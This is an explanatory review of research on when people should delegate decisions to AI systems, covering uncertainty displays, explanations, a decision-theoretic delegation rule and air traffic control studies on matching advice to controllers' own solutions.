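Telling users how sure the AI is should help them see which advice to check. In an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high. Explaining either the AI's verdict or its uncertainty made no difference to their confidence or to how much they said they relied on the AI.

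Showing people how confident the AI is doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, as they should, but made no better decisions overall. They and the AI found the same cases difficult. A controller who is unsure about two aircraft in a storm gains little from a warning that the AI is unsure about them too, unless she can get more information or ask someone else.

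Wording can change how often people accept an AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In another study that *Referential Uncertainty* reviews, hedged language made people less confident and less likely to accept answers but no more accurate. In Park and colleagues' study of flawed reasoning, confident phrases such as "without doubt" made readers less likely to spot errors but did not change their trust or agreement, so measuring trust alone would not have revealed the effect.

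More precise signals of uncertainty don't reliably help people judge an AI's advice. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of marking which parts of an answer were uncertain. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more without helping them find its errors. Marking the relations between statements led them to click fewer links and run fewer searches, perhaps because the marks made them think the checking was already done. According to research cited in *Referential Uncertainty*, an AI's observed accuracy has more effect than its stated confidence on whether people accept its advice.

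### Explanations that people can check

Some experiments find that explanations help. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far to trust the parties in a scenario. With a language model's explanations, their accuracy was 29% higher and their confidence 25% higher than without them. The sample was tiny, and the reported results don't separate the cases in which the model was wrong, so the gain in accuracy could come from following a model that was usually right more often. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) claims a stronger benefit in its title, that explanations can make people less likely to accept bad advice.

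The effort of checking may explain much of the disagreement. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* summarises research in which the value of an explanation depended on how much work it took to use. It also reports that making people think before they see or accept advice can reduce overreliance, though this takes more effort. The results from Palod and colleagues partly fit this. Without an explanation, participants who said they knew the answer to a problem judged the AI correctly 80% of the time, while those who couldn't solve it did worse than chance. These subgroups were small.

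Sources give the user something to check outside the model's own account. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. But a citation can reassure people who never open it, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that citations can increase trust even when they barely support the claim.

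*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface meant to make an AI's answers about research papers easier to check by matching each claim to the evidence for it. The 26 participants trusted the AI less than they did with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. Several made few edits to its answers because they were short of time.

The controller can check the claim "other traffic will soon fill the lower altitude" against her own display in a few seconds, but "90% confident" gives her nothing to check. Even if the claim about traffic is true, the right turn could still be a bad idea, so she also has to check where the turn would take the northern aircraft.

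## Deciding what to delegate

An air traffic controller who delegates has to choose in advance which conflicts to hand over, based on what she knows about the system and herself.

### The delegation rule

She should delegate a case when:

expected value of the AI's decision − cost of checking − cost of lost control > expected value of her own decision

The expected value of a decision is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The controller's priorities determine those values, whether she or the system makes the decision. If she cares most about delay, a turn that saves fuel but causes a long delay is a poor decision, whatever the system's priorities. The value of deciding herself also has to allow for the time and attention she could spend on other traffic.

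After a person delegates to an AI system, supervising it still takes effort. She might look at every tenth turn or read a log at the end of her shift. Checking makes the AI's decisions more valuable if it lets her correct some errors in time, so a little checking may be worth the effort.

Losing control has practical and personal drawbacks. The controller may be unable to take back a turn once the system has sent it, and if she has stopped following the traffic, she will find it harder to step in. These practical drawbacks matter most when a decision is hard to reverse. The personal drawback is that many people like to decide for themselves even when they gain nothing by it. Freundt, Herz and Kopp, in *Choosing (not) to choose*, measured this preference separately from the practical benefits of having a choice. Most people valued choosing for its own sake, but a substantial minority disliked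 it, so for them giving up the decision is a benefit.

### A worked example

Suppose the controller faces 100 conflicts. Sixty are simple, with two aircraft in clear weather, and she chooses the correct turn in 90% of them while the system does so in 80%. The other 40 are complex, with several aircraft around a storm, and she is correct in 65% of them while the system is correct in 95%. Leaving costs aside, the number of correct decisions depends on who handles which conflicts.

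| Who decides | Simple conflicts right | Complex conflicts right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller decides all | 54 | 26 | 80 |
| System decides all | 48 | 38 | 86 |
| Controller decides simple ones, system complex ones | 54 | 38 | 92 |
| System decides simple ones, controller complex ones | 48 | 26 | 74 |

The last row shows the result if she treats the system like a trainee, giving it the conflicts that look easy and keeping those that look hard. This is an easy mistake to make, because people tend to assume that what is hard for them is also hard for an AI. Dividing the conflicts this way produces fewer correct turns than either she or the system would have achieved alone.

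She can benefit from delegating even if she sorts the conflicts imperfectly. If she gives a share *q* of each kind to whoever handles it better, 74 + 18*q* turns will be correct. Tossing a coin for each conflict makes *q* one half and gives 83 correct turns, which is better than deciding everything herself. To beat the 86 that the system achieves alone, she has to assign more than two-thirds of the conflicts correctly. Letting users choose case by case can therefore produce worse results than handing over everything, even when the ideal division would be much better than either.

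The effort of checking and the loss of control matter more to a user who can't tell the two kinds of conflict apart. On complex conflicts, the system finds 30 more right turns per hundred than she does, so delegating them is worthwhile even if these drawbacks are fairly large. If she has to delegate all the conflicts or none, she gains only 6 right turns per hundred by delegating, and much smaller drawbacks would cancel the benefit. In the example, all errors also count as equally serious. If a wrong turn in a storm were far more dangerous than one in clear weather, she would lose even more by keeping the complex conflicts.

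### When the AI has different priorities

The example assumes that the controller and the system agree on what counts as a right turn. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In its model, the person and the AI each have beliefs (the probabilities they give to events) and values (how good they consider each outcome), and the person is uncertain about the AI's. The model also includes a distribution of problems, meaning which decisions come up and how often. This distribution may change when the AI takes over, because the AI may have options that the person lacks. The paper calls this the AI's reach.

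If a person and an AI share the same values, she should be willing to delegate every possible decision to it only if she totally trusts its estimates. Total trust means that whenever she learns that the AI expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she comes to expect at least that amount too.

If their values may differ, the requirement is stricter. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, for her to delegate every possible decision, the AI would have to share every preference she had between two options once she knew its beliefs and values. Suppose they disagree about one pair. Some possible decision has options that differ only in the circumstances where that disagreement arises. The AI would choose the worse option by her standards and could not make up for it in other circumstances, so she would do better to keep that decision, however good the AI's other decisions are.

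The proof requires a sufficiently rich range of options, and its conclusion does not depend on how often a disagreement matters or how much harm it does. A trivial disagreement about fuel rules out universal delegation just as a disregard for safety would. Hardly any human colleague would pass this test either. The result is a good argument against giving an AI authority over every decision that may arise, but it does not show that delegating a large, well-understood class of decisions is unwise.

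A bet on rain shows how someone can delegate without such complete agreement. Alice will be able to buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, but she doesn't yet know the price. She thinks the chance of rain is 50%. Bob will say it is either 60% or 40%, and Alice knows he is much too cautious: it always rains when he says 60% and never when he says 40%.

- If the ticket costs 30 cents, Bob buys it whatever he believes about the weather, as Alice would have done.
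- If it costs 50 cents, Alice would break even on average. Bob buys only when it is going to rain, which earns her an average of 25 cents.
- If it costs 90 cents, Bob never buys, even when rain is certain. Alice would object if she heard his forecast, but without it she wouldn't have bought the ticket either.

Delegating this bet never leaves Alice worse off than deciding alone, although she and Bob would still disagree about some purchases.

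Bob shares Alice's values in that example, but in another he has better information than she does and different values. A box contains −5, 3 or 8 points, each equally likely. Alice would open it and get 2 points on average. Bob can rule out one of the two amounts that aren't in the box before he decides, but his own payoff from opening it is either 4 points higher than Alice's or 3 points lower, with equal probability. If he shared her values, his information would raise her average to 2.33 points. With his actual values, she gets 1.92, so she should open the box herself.

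A person can tolerate more misalignment when they would gain little by deciding alone. Suppose the box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225. Opening it would lose Alice $12.50 on average, so she leaves it shut. Bob can again rule out one wrong amount, but he judges amounts by their square roots, so he considers losing $400 only four times as bad as gaining $25 is good. He takes some risks that Alice would refuse, yet his decisions earn her about $23 on average. Herrmann and colleagues still recommend delegating when Bob charges a $50 fee, but their score also counts missed gains and avoided losses. If only money counts, Alice should delegate only if Bob charges less than about $23, because at $50 she would lose about $27 on average.

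Greater reach can justify delegation even without better information. In one example, Alice can open three boxes whose average contents are 2, 0 and −1.67 points. Bob has the same beliefs and values but can also open two others, worth 2.5 and 5 on average. If all the boxes available to each of them are equally likely to come up, Alice averages 0.67 points and Bob 1.9. A system that can send instructions to neighbouring sectors might likewise resolve conflicts that the controller can't, but it could also cause trouble where she has no influence.

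The model assumes that both parties consistently choose whatever has the highest expected value for them. Herrmann and colleagues accept that this is rarely true in practice. They suggest that people could learn when to delegate by trial and error, though less so as the stakes rise. How well this works depends on the feedback people get.

### Learning from results

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied delegation among trivia players, who got immediate feedback. Twenty-three experienced players formed nine teams and played 24 games, choosing two AI teammates at a time from a pool of 16. In one part of the game, any player, human or AI, could interrupt a question to answer it. A wrong interruption lost points and shut the whole team out of the question. Teams could not check an AI's answer before it was given, but they could mute the AI for the rest of the game, so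 leaving it unmuted was a form of delegation. One AI interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a colourful top hat to answer "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI.

Gor and colleagues estimated how each team would have scored if it had never muted its AIs. Eight of the nine teams did better by muting, and they gained 79% of the extra points they could have gained by knowing in advance how the AIs would answer. Teams muted the AIs more on subjects where they were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning, and let them answer on literature and military history.

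Their timing was poor. Only 9% of mutings came at the best moment, and 73% came too late, when the AI might already have lost the team points. The other 18% came too early, by an average of about ten questions in a 20-question game. The team that lost points by muting was a strong one that muted its AIs too readily.

The same players relied heavily on the AIs' answers when they could see them before deciding. In another part of the game, each team gave its own answer, then saw its AIs' answers, explanations and confidence before choosing a final one. Even muted AIs contributed here. When a team had no answer or wasn't confident, it adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time. The final answers were right 82% of the time, compared with 43% for the teams' first answers and 59% for a randomly chosen AI. Teams rarely gave up a right answer for a wrong one. However, when one AI agreed with a team's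 wrong answer and the other had the right one, the team failed to switch more than 60% of the time.

These teams show that people can sensibly adopt an AI's answers while refusing to let it act alone. How much muting helps is less certain, because nobody can know whether a person would have answered correctly with the AI muted. The question writers also targeted known weaknesses of AI, which made muting more useful than it might be elsewhere. The agents used models that are now old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

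Learning is harder when the result comes late and has several possible causes. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, recruited 30 people to play a naval battle game and analysed the results of 26. Each player divided five aircraft between attack and defence every minute for up to seven minutes. One AI recommended how many aircraft to use for attack, and another how many to use for defence. Players saw the final score only at the end.

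Scores depended mainly on when players sent aircraft to defend. Sending them late and gradually worked best, but the defensive AI tended to send several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. After a bad game, many players kept the same defence and instead delayed their attack, though the timing of the attack affected the score much less. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decisions and the wrong adviser. They inferred this from how people played rather than by asking them what had gone wrong. Some players also changed their defence after losing.

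The players saw every recommendation before acting, so they were adopting the AI's advice rather than delegating decisions to it. But someone deciding whether to let the defensive AI act alone would have to learn from the same kind of result. An air traffic controller who delegates some of her traffic may find after an hour that delays have grown, without knowing whether the cause was turns ordered by the system, by her or by the controller of the next sector.

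### Delegating without feedback

Some users have to delegate without seeing any results. In *Believing vs. Achieving*, Spitzer and Holstein (2026) asked 240 people to judge from someone's age, education, occupation and working hours whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 12 cases, participants could answer themselves or delegate to a simple AI that was right 77% of the time. They rated their own ability and the AI's before starting and again for each case. One group saw charts of how income varied with these characteristics, another saw charts of where the AI was accurate, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

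Participants who saw no charts rated the AI about 10 points out of 100 higher on individual cases than they had in general. Spitzer and Holstein call this gap "AI optimism". Showing only charts of the AI's accuracy reduced it to 3 points, which was not statistically significant. The term "optimism" is misleading, because the groups' average ratings for individual cases ranged from 68% to 75%, slightly below the AI's actual accuracy. Some of the gap may come from the measurements, since participants gave their general ratings by agreeing or disagreeing with statements and rated each case on a slider. This is unlikely to explain all of it, because participants rated themselves on the same two scales and showed no similar gap.

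Participants were more likely to delegate a case when they rated themselves lower than usual on it or the AI higher. Most of the charts strengthened these tendencies, but the charts made no detectable difference to how many final answers were right. When participants felt unusually capable on a case, they tended to keep it, and the final answer was somewhat more likely to be wrong.

Spitzer and Holstein see a disconnect between what leads people to delegate and what improves results. Part of this disconnect is arithmetic, because handing over a case changes the result only if the person and the AI would have answered differently. In the example of the 100 conflicts, moving one from the controller to the system changes the chance of a correct turn by only 10 or 30 percentage points. But the experiment shows that information about an AI can change how people delegate without helping them better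 choose which cases to hand over.

### Differences between people

If people followed the delegation rule, they would be more reluctant to hand over actions that are hard to undo. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) looked for this reluctance among 73 students managing a website. The 16 tasks involved reading, creating, updating or deleting records. One group used only the ordinary pages and buttons, another could also ask an AI assistant to carry out tasks, and a third was told to use the assistant as much as possible.

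Students with an assistant sent it an average of about 0.39 messages per task when deleting or reading records and 0.25 when updating them, but the differences between task types were not statistically significant. Differences between individual students mattered far more, accounting for about half the variation in use of the assistant. Some students hardly used it even though they were told to rely on it.

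Dizon and colleagues call the result on risk inconclusive, because counting messages doesn't show how carefully someone used the assistant. The students also had little to lose if it deleted the wrong record on an experimental website. The study is more informative about effort. Students without the assistant made about 10 clicks per task, compared with fewer than 6 for those told to rely on it, but both groups took just under 50 seconds. Those using the assistant had to write the request, wait for a response and check what it had done, which apparently took up whatever time they saved by clicking less.

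### Delegating to a machine or to a person

When people keep decisions that an AI would make better, researchers have to offer them a human delegate as well to test whether distrust of machines is the reason. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments that did this, one on hiring and one on forecasting, with pay that rewarded good decisions. Participants stated separately how willing they were to delegate to an AI and to another person. They were more willing to delegate to the AI, but they underused both, even when they knew that both performed better than they did.

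People underused both the human and the AI delegate but preferred the AI, which counts against a general distrust of machines. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that people mainly want to keep the decision for themselves. That would explain the underuse, but not the preference for the AI. Perhaps handing a decision to another person feels more like submitting to someone's authority.

Someone who prefers the AI still has to choose the right parts of the work to delegate. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) had 2,234 people produce advertisements with either a human or an AI partner. Teams with an AI produced 50% more advertisements per worker and better text, but human-only teams produced better images.

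The preference for AI can reverse. The Israeli military personnel were more willing to approve strikes based on human intelligence, though they were judging information about a specific target, not delegating the decision. Schaap, a communication researcher at Radboud University, found that how people trade control against other benefits when they delegate depends on the context. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) reviews economic experiments since 2020 and concludes that neither a simple aversion to algorithms nor a simple preference for them fits the evidence. People may underuse good systems and rely too much on bad ones.

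Someone who values control for its own sake may be following the delegation rule when they keep a decision that an AI would make better, because they want control more than the accuracy they give up. This is reasonable when they bear the consequences, as with their own savings. It is much harder to justify when other people bear the risk, as when an air traffic controller keeps a decision about passengers' safety because they enjoy making it.

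People can also delegate too much for personal reasons. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments with 5,639 participants, in which people delegated a real decision about a donation more often to an AI than to another person. They did so partly to shift responsibility, and they also formed convenient beliefs about the AI's ability. *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025) similarly describes AI as an easy and hard-to-monitor way to offload moral responsibility. The delegation rule does not prevent this if the user counts only the benefits to herself. An organisation that applies the rule to decisions about other people has to value outcomes by their effects on those people and leave out the user's relief at not having to decide.

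People also do not necessarily prefer a delegate that decides as they would. TWI's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* describes an experiment on choosing lotteries in which most people delegated to an algorithm that maximised the expected payout, but clearly fewer delegated to one that tried to predict their choices from their earlier ones.

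## Matching the AI's solutions to the user: air traffic control

Air traffic control researchers have spent more than a decade testing whether people prefer a machine that decides as they would. The question was practical, because controllers' reluctance to accept automated advice had already held back several systems for resolving conflicts. Westin's doctoral thesis, *Strategic Conformance* (Delft University of Technology, 2017), attributes part of this reluctance to a mismatch in how controllers and machines solve problems. Earlier systems searched for a mathematically optimal solution, such as the shortest route, while controllers relied on rules of thumb, such as making sure two tracks diverge.

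Strategic conformance is the degree to which a system's solutions match those a particular user would choose. Suppose a controller usually turns one aircraft behind the other and leaves eight nautical miles between them at the closest point. A system that proposes the same turn is highly conformal for her. One that proposes a turn in front of the other aircraft, leaving six miles, is less conformal, even though it respects the usual five-mile minimum. Westin's definition also covers the reasoning a system appears to use, though a system can match the controller's solutions without reasoning as she does.

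The hypothesis is that controllers will accept conformal advice more readily. Westin thinks this may matter most when a system is new, because controllers learn to trust a system by using it but may not use it until they trust it. Conformance doesn't make the advice better, since a system that copies a controller perfectly will also copy her mistakes.

### Replays of the controllers' own solutions

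A proper test needs a system that solves conflicts exactly as each controller does. Nobody had such a system, so the European project MUFASA used recordings instead. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reports early results, and Westin's thesis gives a fuller account.

Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland, including three trainees, solved simulated conflicts by changing the headings or speeds of aircraft. About three weeks later they handled the same traffic, which the researchers had disguised by rotating the map and renaming the points where aircraft entered and left. This time they received advice that they believed came from an automated system. Half of the advice was the controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict, and the other half was a colleague's different but workable solution. Controllers said afterwards that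 they hadn't recognised their own solutions.

The controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own, in 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9. In some runs the system carried out the advice only if the controller approved it (level 5 on the ten-step scale), and in others it did so after 15 seconds unless the controller vetoed it (level 6). The level made no detectable difference, probably because controllers seldom let the time run out.

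Heavy traffic raised acceptance about as much as matching did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice when the sector was busy and 57.0% when it was quiet. Westin suspects that under time pressure they didn't fully evaluate the advice. A high acceptance rate may therefore mean that controllers liked the advice or that they had no time to think of anything better.

The researchers chose the colleagues' solutions because they differed from the controllers' own, so the gap would probably be smaller with a typical colleague's solution. Because all the advice was safe, the experiment can't show whether controllers check a proposal less carefully when it looks like their own work.

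The most striking result was how often controllers rejected their own solutions. TU Delft's project page *MUFASA 2* reports that they rejected 61 of 256, or 23.8%. Westin's thesis gives 64, or 25%, which fits its total of 337 acceptances out of 512. On either count, a machine that exactly reproduced what a controller had done a few weeks earlier would have had about one in four of its proposals rejected.

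### Why controllers disagreed with themselves

Westin, Borst and Hilburn's 2015 follow-up, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, tested three possible reasons with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. Controllers might solve the same conflict differently on different occasions, they might distrust advice because it came from a machine, or the display might not have let them see why the advice made sense.

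The most useful evidence came from showing each controller the same right-angle conflict four times. Their apparent consistency depended on what the researchers compared. Only three of the 14 consistently turned the same aircraft to the right, but 11 consistently preferred either to send the aircraft they turned behind the other one or to send it in front. Four tended to turn both aircraft. Westin's thesis, which analyses all the MUFASA recordings, likewise finds that controllers were consistent in their general approach but not in details such as the exact heading. A replay could therefore propose a turn that the controller had once made but did not usually make.

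Westin and colleagues conclude that this variability could explain the rejections. However, they looked for a pattern on four measures, which made it easier to find one. They report that every controller made the same choice in at least three of the four attempts on at least one measure. Someone who tossed a coin each time to decide between going behind and going in front would be that consistent 62.5% of the time on that measure alone.

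The test of whether controllers distrust automated advice was too small to be conclusive. Researchers told five experienced controllers that the advice they saw came from either a human controller or automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 proposals, though some said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. In questionnaires, they rated the supposedly human advice as slightly safer and more like their own, even though the solutions were identical.

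The trainees compared two versions of a diagram that marks which headings and speeds would lead to a conflict. They found the fuller version easier to understand, but it did not change how much advice they accepted. They accepted 14 of 18 proposals that matched their own style and 12 of 18 that didn't. Westin and colleagues treat this as a replication of the first experiment, but the two-proposal difference was not statistically significant.

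### Personal, group and optimised advice

A later European project, MAHALO, replaced the recordings with machine learning. It also added the question of whether designers should make AI match the controller or make its advice easier to understand. Westin, Borst and colleagues reported the main results in 2022 in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. Thirty-four controllers took part, and the researchers analysed data from 32 of them, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. The Italian group averaged 21 years of experience and the Swedish group 17, compared with two and a half at Shannon.

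The controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand, working through each of six scenarios six times. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that handled the routine traffic and proposed a turn when two aircraft were in conflict. The researchers reused two of the original conflicts, one with tracks that crossed at 68 degrees and the other at 134. Each controller faced each conflict nine times, once for every combination of three kinds of advice and three levels of transparency.

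The kinds of advice came from very different processes:

- **Personal advice** was meant to come from a neural network trained on one controller's solutions, but the networks had too little data to learn reliably. The researchers instead built a model of each controller from patterns in his or her six attempts at the same conflict.
- **Group advice** came from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions. It took an image of the conflict diagram as input and matched it to a choice of aircraft and a range of headings. The Italian version learned from 720 solutions and the Swedish version from 1,296, including the Italian ones.
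- **Optimised advice** ignored the controllers' preferences. A learning algorithm tuned an existing method that treats aircraft as if they repelled each other and were attracted to their destinations. Its aim was to keep them apart with as little detour as possible.

At the lowest level of transparency, controllers saw only a line showing the proposed heading. The middle level added the conflict diagram. The highest level added a written explanation, including how far apart the turn was meant to keep the aircraft. Controllers could accept the turn, change its angle slightly, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude instead. Only the Swedish controllers could reject the advice outright and work with the other aircraft.

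### Results that changed with the site and the conflict

After each proposal, controllers rated how far they agreed with it. The kind of advice they preferred was different in each case.

| Site and conflict | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | Optimised | Personal and group |
| Italy, 134 degrees | No clear overall preference | No clear overall preference |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | Personal and optimised | Group |
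| Sweden, 134 degrees | Personal and group | Optimised |

Personal advice did better than optimised advice in one of four cases and worse in another. Controllers' responses changed with the degree of customisation, but in no consistent direction. The European Union's project summary, CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, also describes the effect as "not in a uniform direction".

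How controllers used the advice mostly fits the ratings. In the Italian 68-degree conflict, they generally accepted the optimised turn unchanged but adjusted the personal and group ones. Their adjustments changed the distance between the aircraft by an average of 0.5 nautical miles for optimised advice, compared with 1.6 for personal and 1.5 for group advice. In the Swedish 134-degree conflict, they generally left the personal and group turns unchanged and often adjusted the optimised one. The fit was weaker in the Swedish 68-degree conflict, where controllers agreed with optimised advice about as much as with personal advice but still tended to adjust it more.

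### Which explanations hold up

Westin and colleagues suspect that the personal models were weak. A few controllers solved a conflict the same way every time, but most varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and how much room they left. Six attempts give little evidence of what such a controller prefers. It is also unclear what the personal advice was. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, an early summary of the project by Bonelli, Borst and colleagues, describes it as an exact replay of the controller's earlier solution, whereas the final paper describes a model built from several solutions.

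The controllers also rated how similar each proposal was to what they would have done, and these ratings support this suspicion. In the Italian 68-degree conflict, they rated the optimised advice as more similar than the personal advice, which was built from their own solutions. The experiment therefore wasn't a fair test of matching in that case.

As the hypothesis predicts, in all three cases with a clear preference, controllers agreed more with the kinds of advice they rated as more like their own. This suggests that strategic conformance may matter even if MAHALO's personal models often failed to achieve it. The evidence is weak, though, because controllers gave both ratings at the same time, and someone who likes a proposal may well decide they would have done the same anyway.

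Despite the different labels, some controllers' personal advice was similar to the optimised or group advice, so the comparison was between nearly identical turns. Other controllers had no close match at all. According to CORDIS, every proposal turned only one aircraft, which doesn't suit a controller who prefers to turn both slightly. Italian controllers also supplied 56% of the solutions that the Swedish "group" model learned from.

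Differences in the optimised advice explain more of the contrast between the two countries. In Italy, the advice came about 20 seconds into the scenario and proposed a small turn of around 15 degrees, which would leave 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles between the aircraft. In Sweden, it came after 96 to 114 seconds and aimed for 10.5 or 10.7 miles, more than twice the minimum. Because the advice differed, the results don't show that Italian controllers are more open to optimised advice than Swedish ones. But these differences can't explain why the Swedish controllers liked the optimised advice in one conflict and disliked it in the other, since both turns came late and aimed for almost the same distance.

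Westin and colleagues put most weight on how much distance each controller prefers to leave between aircraft. For each conflict at each site, they split the controllers in half by how close their usual separation distance was to the target distance in the optimised advice. In the Italian 134-degree conflict with the written explanation, the half with closer preferences typically left the distance unchanged, while the other half typically changed it by about 2.6 miles.

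This explanation is the most promising, but the analysis behind it has limits. The researchers looked for the pattern after seeing the data, and each half had only seven or nine people. In one of the Italian comparisons, a difference of little more than a tenth of a mile could decide which half someone was in. Seven measures, four combinations of site and conflict, and three levels of transparency gave 84 possible comparisons. Westin and colleagues report 11 significant differences, and chance alone would produce about four. Ten of the 11 favoured the half with closer preferences, which is harder to attribute to chance.

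### More transparency and less acceptance

Transparency, meaning how much of the grounds for the advice the display showed, had no significant main effect. The data leaned towards less acceptance with more transparency, although the researchers had expected controllers to respond better. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, controllers agreed less with personal and optimised advice as transparency increased, but more with group advice.

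Westin and colleagues think this happened because the extra information made disagreements visible. A controller can't tell from a line on the screen exactly how much room a turn will leave. If she reads that the turn is meant to leave ten and a half miles and she would have chosen seven, she has a reason to change it. In the analysis by preferred distance, controllers whose preferences were closer to the system's generally responded as well or better when they saw more information, while the others generally responded worse.

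If so, lower acceptance doesn't mean that transparency failed. CORDIS gives the example of a system that works badly, where people should accept less of its advice once they can see how it works. Experiments on explanations in other fields also show that acceptance is a poor measure of how well people judge an AI. But MAHALO didn't test deliberately wrong advice, so it can't show that the extra detail helped controllers catch errors. It shows at most that they used the detail to enforce their own preferences, which may sometimes mean replacing a better turn with a worse one.

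### A firmer conclusion than the results allow

Westin and colleagues conclude that their study "has demonstrated that personalization helps" to make an advisory system more acceptable and easier to work with, but their results make this hard to accept as a general claim. Personal advice had a clear advantage over optimised advice in only one of the four cases. In that case, the optimised advice came late and left an unusually wide gap, so controllers might have preferred almost any ordinary turn to it. They agreed about equally with the personal turn and the group one.

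The project's recommendations contain the same tension. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, say that controllers are more likely to accept a personalised system and that advice based on a group's preferences brings no added benefit. Yet they also advise against designing a system only to mimic the controller. They want it to look for the best solution, consider the controller's preferences where appropriate, and explain why it departs from them. They also recommend checking personalised systems against ordinary performance measures, because a system that faithfully copies one controller may be inefficient.

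Cocchioni and colleagues describe the four combinations of conformance and transparency by how the AI would look to a controller. AI that does the right thing for reasons she can't see is "confusing", and AI that does something strange for reasons she can see is "peculiar". They conclude that the confusing kind brought the greatest benefits, and that a system needs no transparency as long as it does the right thing. This is poor advice for a safety-critical job, because "the right thing" here means what the controller would have done. That may be wrong, and she needs to see some of the AI's reasons to notice when it is.

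MUFASA is still better evidence for matching than MAHALO. Its 16 controllers, most of them qualified, accepted their own solutions more often even though they didn't know whose they were, at least when the alternative was clearly different. MAHALO mainly shows how hard it is to build a system that can match a controller from a few dozen solutions. If controllers care most about separation distance, a designer could fit that one preference and optimise the rest, or let each controller set the distance, which is a different form of customisation.

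### From copying controllers to showing them the options

MAHALO's problem of too little data persists. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (Renkhoff, Ternus and Guleria, 2025) reviews 16 papers from 2015 to 2024. In one of them, researchers recorded more than 570 conflicts to build models of two controllers, and the models could predict only changes of heading. Many controllers prefer to change altitude, so a useful model would need even more data.

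Of the same two controllers, the more consistent one accepted a colleague's solution only if it looked identical to his or her own. The other, who had less radar experience, sometimes adopted the colleague's solution because it seemed more efficient. Two people are far too few to establish a pattern, but if this holds more widely, matching would matter most for experienced controllers, who are also easier to model because they tend to be more consistent.

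Some researchers now look for a compromise between the controller's solution and the most efficient one. A method that the survey describes generates several turns between the two and scores each for conformance and for efficiency. It then selects the turn with the highest weighted total:

score = w × conformance + (1 − w) × efficiency

The controller gets her own solution when *w* is 1 and the most efficient one when *w* is 0. In the study that tested this, controllers liked the conformal advice best, the balanced advice almost as much, and the purely efficient advice least. A designer may therefore be able to gain some efficiency with little loss of acceptance, though according to the survey, nobody has yet established the best balance.

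In 2015, Westin and colleagues suggested that a system could start by closely matching the controller's own solutions, then reduce the match as the controller came to trust its advice. Renkhoff and colleagues also favour this idea. But Westin's thesis warns that personalised systems can win trust regardless of how well they perform. A controller who trusts a system because its advice resembles her own solutions might keep accepting the advice after it changes, without having learned how good the new advice is. According to the survey, researchers have paid little attention to this kind of over-trust in air traffic control.

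Another European project, ARTIMATION, focused on explanation. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) describes its experiment with 11 professional controllers and 10 students. Participants saw the proposed solution alone, a map of many possible solutions, or a step-by-step visual account of the chosen one. Some rejected valid solutions simply because these didn't match their own strategy. The professionals were less optimistic than the students that the visual explanations would improve performance. The researchers recommend such explanations mainly for planning, when controllers have more time.

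The CODA project adapts to the controller by predicting her mental state instead of her solutions. The Technical University of Madrid (UPM) reports improvements in workload, stress and fatigue in the final trials. Such a system could take over routine messages when she is overloaded, without predicting which aircraft she would turn.

Recent work on conflict resolution puts more emphasis on methods that controllers can inspect. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that follows explicit rules and tests its plans in a simulation that allows for uncertainty. The system keeps aircraft on predefined routes, so it chooses from a limited set of options instead of every possible heading. *Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) takes a similar approach to finding routes with several turns. Its planner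 uses the same kind of diagram as MUFASA and MAHALO, and a controller could trace its search step by step. The fastest version finds a path in a Dutch sector in about three milliseconds, quick enough for a controller to try out alternatives while working.

The diagram is further along towards practical use than the personalised advice. Since 2024, the control centre in Maastricht has used a display based on the same concept, which shows controllers where a conflict would arise and lets them choose the turn. Each controller can solve the conflict in her own way, and the system doesn't have to learn her preferences. Zou and colleagues want to add a planner because, they acknowledge, such displays often don't lead controllers to the most efficient solution. They have not yet tested whether controllers find the planner's routes easier to understand or more acceptable when they can trace its search.

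## Matching the AI's priorities to the user: battlefield triage

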